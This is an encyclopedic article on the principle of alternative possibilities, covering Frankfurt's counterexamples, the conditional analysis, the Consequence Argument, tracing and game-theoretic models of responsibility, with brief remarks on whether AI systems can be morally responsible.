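# The "could have done otherwise" test of responsibility in philosophy, law, game models and AI

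## The principle, the kinds of responsibility and the vocabulary of games

The principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) is a thesis in moral philosophy about when people deserve praise or blame for what they do. It holds that a person is "morally responsible for what he has done only if he ...". The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its name and this usual wording in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), though most later authors write "alternative" rather than "alternate".

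The idea is much older than the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), most Greek, medieval and early modern philosophers took it for granted, though the Stoics, Augustine, Aquinas and Hobbes did not. Frankfurt reported that by the 1960s practically nobody in the free will debate questioned it, although they disagreed about almost everything else. He stated the principle to reject it, and philosophers have argued about his counterexamples ever since.

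Much of the principle's appeal comes from ordinary excuses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kurt takes John's lunch in a cafeteria. When John blames him, Kurt answers "I had no choice", and it turns out that a bully forced him to do it. Most people would then drop the blame, or at least shift it to the bully. They would probably react the same way if a neurological disorder had compelled Kurt to steal, or if somebody had brainwashed him. These stories have little in common except that Kurt had to take the lunch, which suggests that the excuse works because he had no alternative. But a brainwashed or severely ill person also lacks capacities other than the ability to do something else, and an opponent of PAP can say that the loss of those capacities is what excuses him.

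### A necessary condition

Under PAP, someone who could not have done otherwise is not responsible, but the words "only if" leave open whether someone who could have done otherwise is responsible. Suppose Kurt picked up John's lunch because he reasonably mistook it for his own. He could have left it on the table, but few people would call him a thief.

In that version, Kurt lacked knowledge. Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, and hold that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient. PAP is one account of what control requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a man who presses a button on a wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. The man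 could have left the button alone. Whether he is to blame depends on why he did not know what it did, for example on whether he had walked past a sign warning him about it.

### Why determinism matters here

PAP would be a modest rule about excuses if alternatives were missing only now and then. Philosophers worry that they might be missing always. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix a single future. Incompatibilism is the view that nobody could be morally responsible if determinism were true. Compatibilism is the view that people could be. (Many authors define the two positions in terms of free will instead of responsibility.)

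PAP supplies half of a short argument for incompatibilism:

1. If determinism is true, Kurt could not have done anything except take the lunch.
2. If Kurt could not have done anything except take the lunch, he is not morally responsible for taking it.
3. So if determinism is true, Kurt is not morally responsible for taking it.

The second step is PAP applied to Kurt. The argument doesn't depend on Kurt or on lunches, so if it works, it works for every act. A compatibilist must therefore deny one of the steps. Some deny the first and claim that people in a deterministic world can still do otherwise, in the sense of "can" that matters for blame. Others accept the first step and reject PAP.

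### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses, and PAP concerns only one of them. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, contrasts two easily confused sentences. "He is responsible for his daughter's education" means that her education is his duty. "He is responsible for his daughter's poor education" means that her poor education is his fault. PAP is about fault and its favourable counterpart, credit.

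Fault also differs from causation. To be causally responsible for something is to be a cause of it, though not necessarily the only or main one. A storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck, and a small child for a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* adds the case of an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The adult clearly helped cause the explosion but may not be to blame for it.

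To be morally responsible is to be a fit target of praise or blame, and of the feelings that go with them, such as gratitude and resentment. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for this in a framework meant for engineers and accident investigators. The person must have been a cause of what happened, must have been able in practice to choose not to cause it, and must have been in a position to foresee the consequences. The second condition is close to the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP).

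Legal liability means exposure to a legal sanction, either punishment or an order to pay compensation. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, uses the example of a broken Ming vase to distinguish it from the other two kinds of responsibility. In every version of the example, a guest walking down a hall knocks the vase over and is therefore causally responsible.

- If a running child slammed into the guest, the guest had no control and is not to blame.
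- If someone had just put the vase behind a door that the guest opened, the guest could not have known about it and is not to blame either.
- If the guest was merely careless, the owner can fairly blame them, but they have not committed the English offence of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness.

In the careless version the criminal law is more lenient than morality, but it can also be harsher. Some English offences carry strict liability, which means that a court can convict without proof of fault. Duff cites a drunk man convicted of being drunk on a highway although police officers had carried him there, and a water pollution offence that a person can commit without being able to know it. He thinks such convictions are unjust because a faultless person does not deserve the condemnation that a conviction expresses. This moral criticism of the law makes sense only if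 legal and moral responsibility can differ.

Even causation is less closely tied to responsibility in law than in morality. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both moral responsibility and liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical systems that contain AI, points out that vicarious responsibility is an exception. An employer may have to pay for harm done by an employee even if the employer did nothing to contribute to it.

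### Actions, omissions and consequences

People are responsible for different sorts of things, and PAP needs a slightly different wording for each. Meghan puts salt in Sean's tea. Her action is ruining the tea, and its consequence is that the tea is ruined. Luke, a lifeguard who does not care, watches a swimmer drown. His failure to attempt a rescue is an omission, and the swimmer's death is a consequence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry from which both examples come gives three versions of the principle:

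| Responsibility for | Requires that the person |
|---|---|
| an action | could have done otherwise |
| an omission | could have done the thing they left undone |
| a consequence | could have prevented it |

Under the version of the principle for omissions, Luke is not responsible for failing to save the swimmer if the sea was too rough for any rescue. He may still be responsible for failing to try, or for not calling for help, since he could have done either.

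The versions for actions and for consequences can lead to different verdicts on the same event. Suppose a second prankster would have salted Sean's tea if Meghan had not, and she could not have stopped him. Under the version for actions, Meghan can still be blamed for salting the tea, because she could have refrained. But she is not responsible for the ruined tea under the version for consequences, because it would have been ruined anyway. Many people will find that too lenient.

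Which version matters most is disputed. Van Inwagen thinks that people mostly assign fault for states of affairs and seldom for acts. If a neighbour promises to feed a cat but does not, and the cat starves, the owner is likely to complain that it is his fault that the cat is dead, rather than that it is his fault that he did not feed it. *Reply to van Inwagen*, a response to an earlier paper of his, quotes a principle based on this idea: an agent is responsible for a fact only if the agent was once able to act so that it would not have been a fact. Because the principle says "was once able", the relevant choice can lie far in the past. The principle also shifts attention from the act to the result, which is what game models describe.

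### The vocabulary of games

When several parties contribute to a result, it is harder to say what each of them could have prevented. Logicians and computer scientists study such cases with games, which are mathematical descriptions of who can do what and what then happens. A game in this sense need not involve competition or play.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use an example they credit to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Two factories stand on a river, and each decides whether to pollute it. The fish die only if both factories pollute.

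| | B pollutes | B does not pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **A pollutes** | fish die | fish live |
| **A does not pollute** | fish live | fish live |

An *agent* is anything given a choice in the model, here factory A and factory B. A company or a computer program can be an agent in this sense, and calling it one implies nothing about its mind. In moral philosophy, by contrast, a responsible agent needs mental capacities that small children lack.

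An *action* is one of the options open to an agent, here to pollute or not. An *action profile* lists one action for each agent. With two factories and two actions each, there are 2 × 2 = 4 profiles, one for each cell of the table. The *outcome* is what results from a profile, here whether the fish live or die.

Each added factory doubles the number of profiles in the table, so ten factories would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Jiang and Naumov therefore replace the table with a logical formula. The variable *a* is 1 if factory A pollutes and 0 if it does not, and *b* is defined in the same way for factory B. The requirement that the fish survive is then ¬(*a* ∧ *b*), or "not both *a* and *b*", which gives the same information as the table.

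A *coalition* is any set of agents considered as acting together. They need not have any agreement or even contact with each other. Factory A alone is a coalition with two possible actions. The two factories together are a coalition with four possible joint actions, one for each profile.

A *strategy* is a plan that specifies what an agent does at every point where it has to act. In the table, each factory acts once without knowing what the other has chosen, so a strategy is a single action. The two can differ when agents act in sequence. Suppose factory A chooses first and factory B sees A's choice before making its own. A *game tree* shows this as a diagram of branching paths. It starts at a single point, where A chooses. Each of A's two actions leads to a separate point where B chooses, and each of B's actions leads to an end point with an outcome. The tree has four paths, and the fish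 die at the end of one of them.

Factory A still has two strategies. Factory B now has four, because its plan must cover both of the situations in which it may find itself:

| B's strategy | Outcome if A pollutes | Outcome if A does not pollute |
|---|---|---|
| always pollute | fish die | fish live |
| never pollute | fish live | fish live |
| do the same as A | fish die | fish live |
| do the opposite of A | fish live | fish live |

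Suppose both factories pollute and the fish die. An observer on the bank cannot tell whether B was following the plan "always pollute" or the plan "do the same as A", because the two differ only in what B would have done if A had kept the river clean. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. A strategy contains counterfactuals whenever it covers situations that never arise, so games are a convenient place to state a principle about what someone could have done.

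### Three open questions

Philosophers still dispute whether PAP is true. If Frankfurt was right, a person can be fully to blame for something they could not have avoided, and the excuse "I had no choice" works for some reason other than the lack of alternatives.

It is also unclear how much of the principle a formal version captures. Jiang and Naumov quote Frankfurt's sentence as a definition of responsibility, and they interpret "could have done otherwise" as having a strategy that guarantees prevention of the outcome. This treats a necessary condition as a complete definition and leaves out the knowledge condition. It also takes the alternatives as given. Whoever draws up the table decides what each factory can do, whereas philosophers often disagree about what an agent could have done.

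It is also disputed whether artificial agents can be responsible. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". Other philosophers reach the same conclusion for different reasons, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. If PAP is false, the lack of a choice does not by itself show that a machine cannot be responsible. And if a machine has no choice merely because prior causes fix its behaviour, then under determinism the people who built it have no choice either.

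## What it means to say that someone could have done otherwise

Excuses like Kurt's are evidence for PAP, but an opponent can explain them in other ways. Philosophers have therefore tried to derive the principle from something more basic.

### Reasons to accept the principle

The simplest argument for PAP appeals to fairness. It seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid, and unfair blame is inappropriate. But anyone who doubts PAP will probably doubt this claim about fairness too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on PAP points out, ideas about fair blame belong to the disputed practice of praising and blaming, so the appeal to fairness may only restate the principle.

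A stronger argument uses the maxim that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually associate with Kant. Nobody has a duty to end world hunger single-handedly, because nobody can. Now suppose that Kristin robs a bank:

1. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing the bank, she ought not to have robbed it.
2. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained.
3. So if Kristin is blameworthy for robbing the bank, she could have refrained.

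Premise 2 applies the maxim to Kristin. Premise 1 seems true, though some dispute it. The conclusion is PAP as it applies to blame, even though PAP appears in neither premise.

The argument does not extend to praise. If Kristin pulls a child out of a river, she does what she ought to do, and the maxim implies only that she could do it, not that she could have left the child there. In *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities*, Copp (1997) therefore defends PAP as a principle about blameworthiness. He argues that anyone who rejects it in that form must give up the maxim or some other assumption that looks harmless. Some philosophers are willing to give up the maxim, because a debtor who has gambled away the money still seems to have a duty to repay it.

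David Widerker similarly argues that someone who blames another person must be able to say what that person should have done instead. In one example, Trent coughs loudly during Maggie's lecture because a bug has flown into his mouth. If she glares at him, he can ask what she would have had him do. To blame Trent is to expect that he should have acted differently, and Maggie cannot reasonably expect that if she has no answer. The question is hard to dismiss, but the example gives PAP little support, because an opponent of PAP can agree that Trent is blameless and explain it by the fact that he did not cough for any reason of his own.

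Another argument starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that an event in a person's life is an action only if the person had an alternative to it. On this view, stumbling and blushing are things that happen to people. If this is right, every action that deserves praise or blame requires an alternative. But an addict who cannot resist a drug still seems to *take* it, which is more than having something happen to him.

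### Possibility, feeling and ability

All these arguments rely on the word "could", which is hard to define. It must mean more than logical possibility. There is no contradiction in a skydiver floating in mid-air after she jumps, but she cannot do it. The agent's own feeling of being able or unable to do something is not a reliable guide either. One smoker may feel able to resist a cigarette when the craving is in fact too strong, and another may feel too weak to resist when a little effort would have been enough.

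Philosophers also distinguish two kinds of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball to an equally good player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. Both have the *general ability* to serve, which is a matter of skill. Only the player on the court has the *specific ability*, which also requires that nothing in her circumstances prevents her from serving.

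In everyday life, people often excuse a failure because the person lacked a specific ability. If somebody had locked Luke the lifeguard in his hut, he would still have known how to swim, but nobody would blame him for failing to reach the swimmer.

### The conditional analysis

According to the *conditional analysis*, "he could have done otherwise" means "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to". David Hume suggested something like it in the eighteenth century, and the British philosophers G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer defended versions in the twentieth. In Moore's example, a man could have walked a mile in twenty minutes this morning but could not have run two miles in five, though he did neither. On this analysis, the difference is that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but would not have run two miles in five minutes whatever he chose.

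The analysis appeals to compatibilists because it makes the ability to do otherwise consistent with determinism. A person's choice is one of the causes of what they do, so a different choice would have had a different effect. Even if earlier events caused Kurt to choose to take the lunch, he would have left it on the table if he had chosen to.

Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, argued that Moore had misunderstood the word "if". "I can if I choose" implies that I can, whereas "I pant if I run" does not imply that I am panting. Austin compared the first sentence to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them". The biscuits are there whether or not anybody wants them, and likewise the ability does not depend on whether I choose.

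That point concerns sentences that already contain "can if", so Austin allowed that "I could have done it" might still mean "I would have succeeded if I had tried", which has no "can". His counterexample, in a footnote, is a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. The golfer did try and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. He also doesn't mean that he would have holed it in better conditions, since he is talking about "conditions as they precisely were".

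A defender of the conditional analysis can reply that the golfer has the general ability to hole short putts but lacked the specific ability on this occasion, since something must have caused the miss. Austin anticipated this appeal to causes. He answered that the ordinary meaning of "can" does not include the modern belief that everything has an explanation, and that human abilities sometimes fail for no reason. How strong the putt example is therefore depends on whether one accepts his view of "can".

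A different objection does more damage. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, considers a murderer and compares two statements:

- (a) He could have done otherwise.
- (b) If he had chosen to do otherwise, he would have done otherwise.

The two statements do not mean the same thing, because (b) can be true while (a) is false. Suppose the murderer could not have chosen to hold his fire. It may still be true that he would not have shot if he had chosen not to, but he could not have done anything except shoot. To get from (b) to (a), we also need to know that he could have *chosen* otherwise. If we apply the conditional analysis to that claim too, we then have to ask whether he could have chosen to choose otherwise, and so on.

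Keith Lehrer gave a case that does not involve determinism. Someone offers a bowl of small red sugar balls to a man who has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since nothing is wrong with his arm. But he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to take one. Donald Davidson proposed replacing the choice in the analysis with suitable desires and beliefs, but this does not help, because the man cannot have the desire either.

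These examples matter for PAP because the principle ought to excuse people with compulsions and phobias. If an analysis implies that they could have done otherwise, PAP no longer excuses them.

### The Consequence Argument

Peter van Inwagen argued, without analysing "could", that nobody in a deterministic world could ever have done otherwise, because nobody can change the past or the laws of nature. Gustafsson's *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* describes the argument's aim as showing that, under determinism, no one has or ever had any choice about anything.

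The best-known version uses a little logic. Let *P₀* be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were people, *L* the laws of nature, and *P* the statement that Kurt takes John's lunch. The symbol □ means "necessarily", and → means "if ... then". N*p* means that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p* is true. The argument needs two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about what is necessarily true.
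- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Beta looks plausible in examples. If nobody has a choice about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, and nobody has a choice about whether all life will end if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life will end. The argument runs as follows:

1. □((*P₀* ∧ *L*) → *P*). This is what determinism implies.
2. □(*P₀* → (*L* → *P*)). This is line 1 rearranged.
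3. N(*P₀* → (*L* → *P*)). From line 2 by Alpha.
4. N*P₀*. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(*L* → *P*). From lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N*L*. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. N*P*. From lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So Kurt had no choice about taking the lunch. Since *P* could be any true statement about what anybody does, the same goes for every other act.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta. A fair coin lies in a drawer and nobody tosses it. Nobody has a choice about the fact that it does not land heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that nobody has a choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails. But anybody with access to the drawer could have tossed it. The flaw is real but can be repaired. A common repair avoids the counterexample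 by taking as its premise that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws combined, and allowing inferences only to what follows from them with strict necessity.

The conclusion is about ability, and drawing a conclusion about responsibility from it requires the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns against confusing the two issues.

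### Compatibilist answers

David Lewis denied that the argument works even as an argument about ability. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle introduce his view with the example of a judge who has just put her hand down on her desk. The question is whether she was able to raise it instead. Under determinism, if she had raised it, either the whole past would have been different or some law of nature would have failed. Lewis thought that the past would have been almost the same, with a tiny violation of the actual laws shortly before she moved.

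Lewis distinguished two claims to explain why this does not mean the judge could work miracles. The weaker claim is that she was able to do something such that, *if* she had done it, a law would have been broken. The stronger is that she was able to break a law, meaning that her act would itself have been the violation or have caused it. Lewis accepted only the weaker claim. If "having a choice about the laws" requires only the weaker ability, line 6 is false. If it requires the power to cause a violation, line 6 is true but the conclusion no longer follows, because raising her hand would not have caused the violation that came before it.

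Philosophers dispute whether Lewis was entitled to the distinction. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends him against van Inwagen's charge that free action would require an ability to perform miracles. But she thinks Lewis's view of what laws are leaves him unable to rule out that people have this ability. To fix this, she proposes a broadly conditional account of abilities, which incompatibilists tend to reject. Lewis sketched a new account in notes that came to light after his death in 2001, on which a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to their doing it. A compatibilist who adopts this account still has to show that the distant past and the laws are not obstacles.

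Another answer tries to save what was right in the conditional analysis. Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in styrofoam is fragile, although it would not break if struck. "It would break if struck" is therefore a poor definition of fragility, but that is no reason to think fragility mysterious. The conditional analysis of ability may have failed for the same reason, in which case it would be better to define abilities directly as dispositions. In Fara's version, a person is able to do something in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try to in those circumstances.

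Dispositions survive determinism easily. A sugar cube is soluble even if the past and the laws guarantee that it will never get wet, and a silent person still has the ability to speak. By the same reasoning, Kurt still had the ability to leave the lunch alone. (These philosophers use the same idea against Frankfurt's counterexamples.)

Randolph Clarke objects that this is not the ability that matters. Suppose that something would stop a person from acting if they tried, and that neither its presence nor its effect is up to them. They may keep the capacity to act, but whether they exercise it is not up to them. The dispositionalist can consistently answer that such a person lacks only the specific ability, but PAP would then require only general ability, which Luke still had in his locked hut. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, add that the new theory shares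 some of the old one's problems.

Van Inwagen also objected more generally that a compatibilist who analyzes "can" in a way that makes ability compatible with determinism has so far only stated a premise, and that the Consequence Argument is a reason to think that premise false. This objection seems right if the aim is to convert an incompatibilist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities mentions the more modest aim of explaining to people who already doubt the Consequence Argument how ability and determinism could be compatible.

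### List's levels of description

In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) accepts both that agents need more than one course of action really open to them and that physics may be deterministic. He argues that the two are compatible because possibility is always relative to a level of description. Physics describes particles, while psychology and economics describe people with beliefs, goals and options, and leave out most of the physical detail. Many different physical states therefore count as the same state of the agent.

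In the diagram below, *p1*, *p2* and *p3* are three complete physical states, each with exactly one future. They differ only in details too fine to appear in a psychological description, so all three correspond to the same agent-level state *K*, in which Kurt is hungry and looking at John's lunch.

```
PHYSICAL LEVEL                  AGENT LEVEL

p1 ----> takes the lunch              +----> takes the lunch
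p2 ----> takes the lunch         K ---|
p3 ----> leaves the lunch             +----> leaves the lunch
```

There is no branching on the left. On the right, *K* has two possible futures, because some of the physical states that it covers lead to one and some to the other. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, and that neither description is the mistaken one. (He has also applied this approach to whether AI systems could have free will.)

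The mathematics is sound, but branching alone is not choice. A spinning coin also has two possible futures if the description omits its exact speed and position, but it does not choose between them. Anthony Kenny made the related point that someone who draws a card unseen from a pack may well draw a red one, but cannot necessarily do so on request.

List agrees that random forks are not enough. He thinks Kurt differs from the coin because nobody can explain human behaviour without treating people as choosing between options. For example, we explain why a taxi driver takes passengers where they ask to go by referring to his goals and to what else he might have done, and an account of his particles would leave these out. An incompatibilist can accept this and still object that Kurt was in fact in state *p1*, which leads only to taking the lunch, and that he had no say in being in *p1* instead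 of *p3*. List would regard this as applying physical possibility to a question about agents. They therefore disagree about whether the physical details count when one asks what Kurt could have done.

### Which facts to hold fixed

To ask whether someone could have done otherwise is to keep some facts as they were, let others vary, and see whether a different act fits. The rival accounts disagree about which facts to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on PAP illustrates this with a robbery that has nothing to do with determinism. A mugger says "your money or your life" to Keyne, who hands over his wallet, and the question is whether Keyne could have refused.

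Keyne could have refused if we hold fixed only that he controlled his arm and understood what refusing involved. If we also hold fixed that he was rational and valued his life far more than his money, he could not have refused. Both answers are natural, and we cannot choose between them from the facts of the robbery.

| Account | What stays fixed for Keyne | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence Argument | the entire past and all the laws | nothing |
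| Lewis | nearly all of the past and the laws | a tiny violation of law just before he acts |
| Conditional analysis | his powers and surroundings | his choice |
| General ability | his skills | his circumstances |
| List | his state as psychology describes it | the physical details beneath it |

Some philosophers of language conclude that "can" has no single meaning and that the context of a conversation determines which facts stay fixed. If a thief has stolen Jane's bicycle, "Jane can ride a bicycle" is true in a conversation about her skills and false in one about how she will get home. This explains the word well but is less satisfying as an account of responsibility, since what a person deserves should not depend on what other people are discussing.

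Ability also comes in degrees. Threats, disorders and hypnotic suggestions range from mild to overwhelming, with no obvious point at which an alternative disappears. Neither fact refutes PAP, because judgments of responsibility may vary with context and by degree in the same way. But they mean that nobody can draw a definite conclusion about Keyne from PAP without specifying which facts to hold fixed.

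### Tracing

We also need to specify when the alternative must have been available. Tom becomes violent when drunk. One evening he drinks willingly, and by midnight he is so drunk and angry that he cannot stop himself punching someone. If PAP required an alternative at the moment of the punch, Tom would be excused. Hardly anyone would accept that, because he could have stayed sober.

When philosophers hold someone responsible for an unavoidable act because of an earlier choice that was avoidable, they call this *tracing*. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, and it applies to praise as well as blame. Martin Luther, ordered to recant, is supposed to have said that he could do no other. If his conscience left him no alternative, he may still deserve credit for refusing, provided his earlier choices helped form that conscience.

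The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on PAP amends the principle accordingly, following a formulation by Alfred Mele. A person is morally responsible for what they did at a time *t* only if

- they could have done otherwise at *t*, or
- the psychological character from which they acted at *t* is partly the product of an earlier act of theirs, performed when they could have done otherwise.

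The amended principle covers Tom only if "character" includes passing states such as drunkenness. Even then, his ignorance might excuse the punch if he had never been drunk before and did not know that alcohol made him violent.

Tracing does not weaken the Consequence Argument, which applies to Tom's first drink as much as to his punch. Tracing also has to end somewhere. Chisholm argues that if a man is responsible for the desires that led him to act, there must have been a time when it was in his power to acquire them or not. Under PAP, every case of responsibility therefore leads back to at least one act the person could have avoided at the time. Philosophers call responsibility for such an act *direct*. A counterexample to the amended principle must show someone directly responsible for an act they could not have avoided when they performed it.

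## Frankfurt's counterexamples and the replies to them

Frankfurt approached PAP through coercion, one of the excuses that make the principle look obvious. He denied that the missing alternative is what excuses someone like Kurt, whom a bully forces to take John's lunch. He imagined a man called Jones who decides, for reasons of his own, to do something. Somebody then threatens Jones with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and Jones does it. Whether Jones is responsible depends on what moved him:

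- A stubborn Jones does whatever he has decided, at any cost. The threat has no effect on him and he is fully responsible. But he is no counterexample to PAP, because the threat would not have stopped him from doing something else.
- A panicked Jones forgets his own decision and acts from fear alone. He is not responsible for the act, though he may be responsible for having decided on it earlier.
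- A level-headed Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it. But he acts on the decision he had already made, and fear plays no part.

Frankfurt thought the level-headed Jones just as responsible as he would have been without the threat. A defender of PAP can reply that this Jones had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty. Frankfurt changed the example to avoid arguing about what "could" means here.

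### Black and Jones

In the new example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against what Black wants. In that case, Black will make sure that Jones decides, and acts, as Black wishes. As it happens, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it, so Black never intervenes.

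Frankfurt let his readers choose any method for Black that they would accept as leaving Jones unable to do otherwise. Black might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's nerves. A machine or a force of nature could also replace Black.

Most later authors use a more specific version by the American philosopher John Martin Fischer, in which Black is a neurosurgeon who secretly put a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat, a computer will use the device to make him decide to vote for the Republican. Jones shows no such inclination and votes for the Republican on his own.

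Frankfurt claimed that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black. He argued that Jones would have done the same thing in the same way if Black had not been there. The fact that Jones could not have done otherwise therefore does not help explain what he did, and Frankfurt saw no reason to give it any weight in judging him.

Such a *Frankfurt case* needs circumstances that make an act inevitable without bringing it about. In the examples that make PAP attractive, the same thing does both. Kaiserman's *Alternative possibilities in context* shows how to turn such an example into a Frankfurt case. Ann has kleptomania, and an irresistible urge makes her steal Cecilia's bag. She is not responsible, and PAP seems to explain why. Now suppose that Ann steals the bag for her own reasons while her kleptomania is dormant. If she had decided against stealing, an irresistible urge would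 have made her steal anyway. She still could not have avoided the theft, but now she seems blameworthy. Kaiserman argues that finding fault with one example cannot save PAP, because the same method turns any case that supports the principle into a case against it.

Fischer (2012) traces the pattern to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a room with somebody he has longed to see, and who gladly stays, unaware that the door is locked. This example is weaker than Frankfurt's because the man could still have decided to leave and tried the door, so we can credit him with the decision and not with the staying. Black's device removes this alternative too, since it would control the decision as well as the act.

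### Whether Jones had an alternative after all

One group of replies accepts that Jones is responsible and looks for something he could have done differently. He could have shown an inclination to vote for the Democrat, but an inclination is hardly an act, and it comes before the vote we blame him for. A better suggestion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on PAP takes from Naylor, is that Jones could have avoided voting for the Republican *on his own*. If he had leaned toward the Democrat, the computer would have caused him to vote for the Republican.

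Fischer called such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and answered that they are not robust enough to matter. If the computer had stepped in, it would have controlled Jones, and he would not have chosen anything. It is hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for what he does when the computer does not step in.

Some defenders of PAP reply that an alternative need not be robust, because even a flicker indicates that nothing determined Jones's choice. That may be true, but then his responsibility seems to depend on how his choice came about, and the alternative is only a sign of that. Others say that in the version where the computer steps in, Jones does otherwise by refraining from the choice he actually made.

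Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, supports this second idea. On her reading, PAP requires only that Jones could have *not* performed the act, even if he could not have performed a different one. She argues that Black could never force an *action* on anybody. Jim has not danced if an earthquake shakes his limbs exactly as they move when he dances the samba, and he has not shot anyone if someone else presses his finger against a trigger. Likewise, if a computer fires Jones's neurons and he cannot resist, the result is not his action. Jones could therefore have failed to perform the action of voting for the Republican.

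Black might intervene more gently, so that Jones would still be acting. Alvarez argues that it wouldn't then follow that the act was unavoidable. Someone who took the train to London, and would otherwise have taken the coach, could still have stayed at home. Her argument is good if one accepts that an action must be avoidable, but anyone who thinks that an addict with an irresistible craving still *takes* the drug will reject it.

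A simpler reply is that Jones keeps the general ability to vote for the Democrat, since the device never interferes with him. But Luke also kept his general ability to swim while he was locked in his hut, and PAP ought to excuse him.

Kaiserman examines a reply based on the fact that what someone "could" do depends on what we hold fixed. Perhaps PAP uses a sense of "could" that ignores people like Black. List's proposal to hold fixed only the agent's psychological state seems to provide this sense, because Black is not part of Jones's psychology, though List himself prefers the flicker reply. But Kaiserman points out that Ann's psychological state, even when kleptomania drives her, is compatible with somebody injecting her with a cure just before she steals. On List's reading, then, she too could have done otherwise, and PAP no longer excuses her. We could also hold fixed the absence of a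 cure, but then we need a reason not to hold fixed Black's presence.

Joseph Campbell's reason is that we may ignore whatever played no part in causing the act. This gives the right verdict on Ann in both stories. Kaiserman compares Campbell's version of PAP to the claim that a man is a bachelor only if he can walk on Mars, with "can" defined so that it is true of all unmarried men and nobody else. The claim is true, but Mars has nothing to do with being a bachelor. Likewise, Campbell's version may be true only because he has built into "could" the facts about causes that, on Frankfurt's view, determine who is responsible.

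### The dilemma about the early sign

A different objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Suppose Jones twitches before deciding to vote for the Republican, and the computer stays idle because it detects the twitch. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet argued that the example then fails however we fill in the details.

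If the twitch, or whatever causes it, determines the decision, an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the twitch leaves the decision open, Jones could have twitched and then decided to vote for the Democrat, so he had a real alternative. Either way, Jones is not both responsible and without an alternative.

The dilemma should not trouble compatibilists, who can say that Jones is responsible even if the twitch determined his decision. But Frankfurt's example was supposed to persuade people on both sides, and the dilemma prevents that. So most of the philosophers it targets have tried to build a case that works even for *libertarians*, which in this debate means people who believe that we have free will and that determinism is therefore false.

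Fischer is an exception, because he accepts a case in which the twitch determines the decision. Even if Jones is then not responsible, Black isn't the reason, since Black does nothing. So Black can take away Jones's alternatives without taking away his responsibility, which is enough to refute PAP. A critic can answer that if the twitch determines the decision, it has already left Jones with no alternative for Black to take away.

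Derk Pereboom instead made the sign something that must happen before the agent can choose differently. Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. Only a strong moral reason could change his mind, and even that might not be enough. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe choose to evade the tax if it detects one. No such reason occurs to him, and he evades the tax on his own. The reason could still have occurred to him at any moment before he decided, so its absence up to then did not settle what he would do. But he could not have chosen to pay, because he would first have had to think of the reason, and the device would then have acted.

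Philosophers call this a *buffer case* because Joe would have to pass through a buffer of moral thought before he could choose to pay. It avoids both sides of the dilemma as originally stated. Its weakness is that Joe could still have thought of the moral reason, and if he had, the device would have caused the evasion. This revives the dispute over whether such a possibility is a robust alternative or another flicker. *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives* (Paskell, 2025) raises a dilemma for these cases too.

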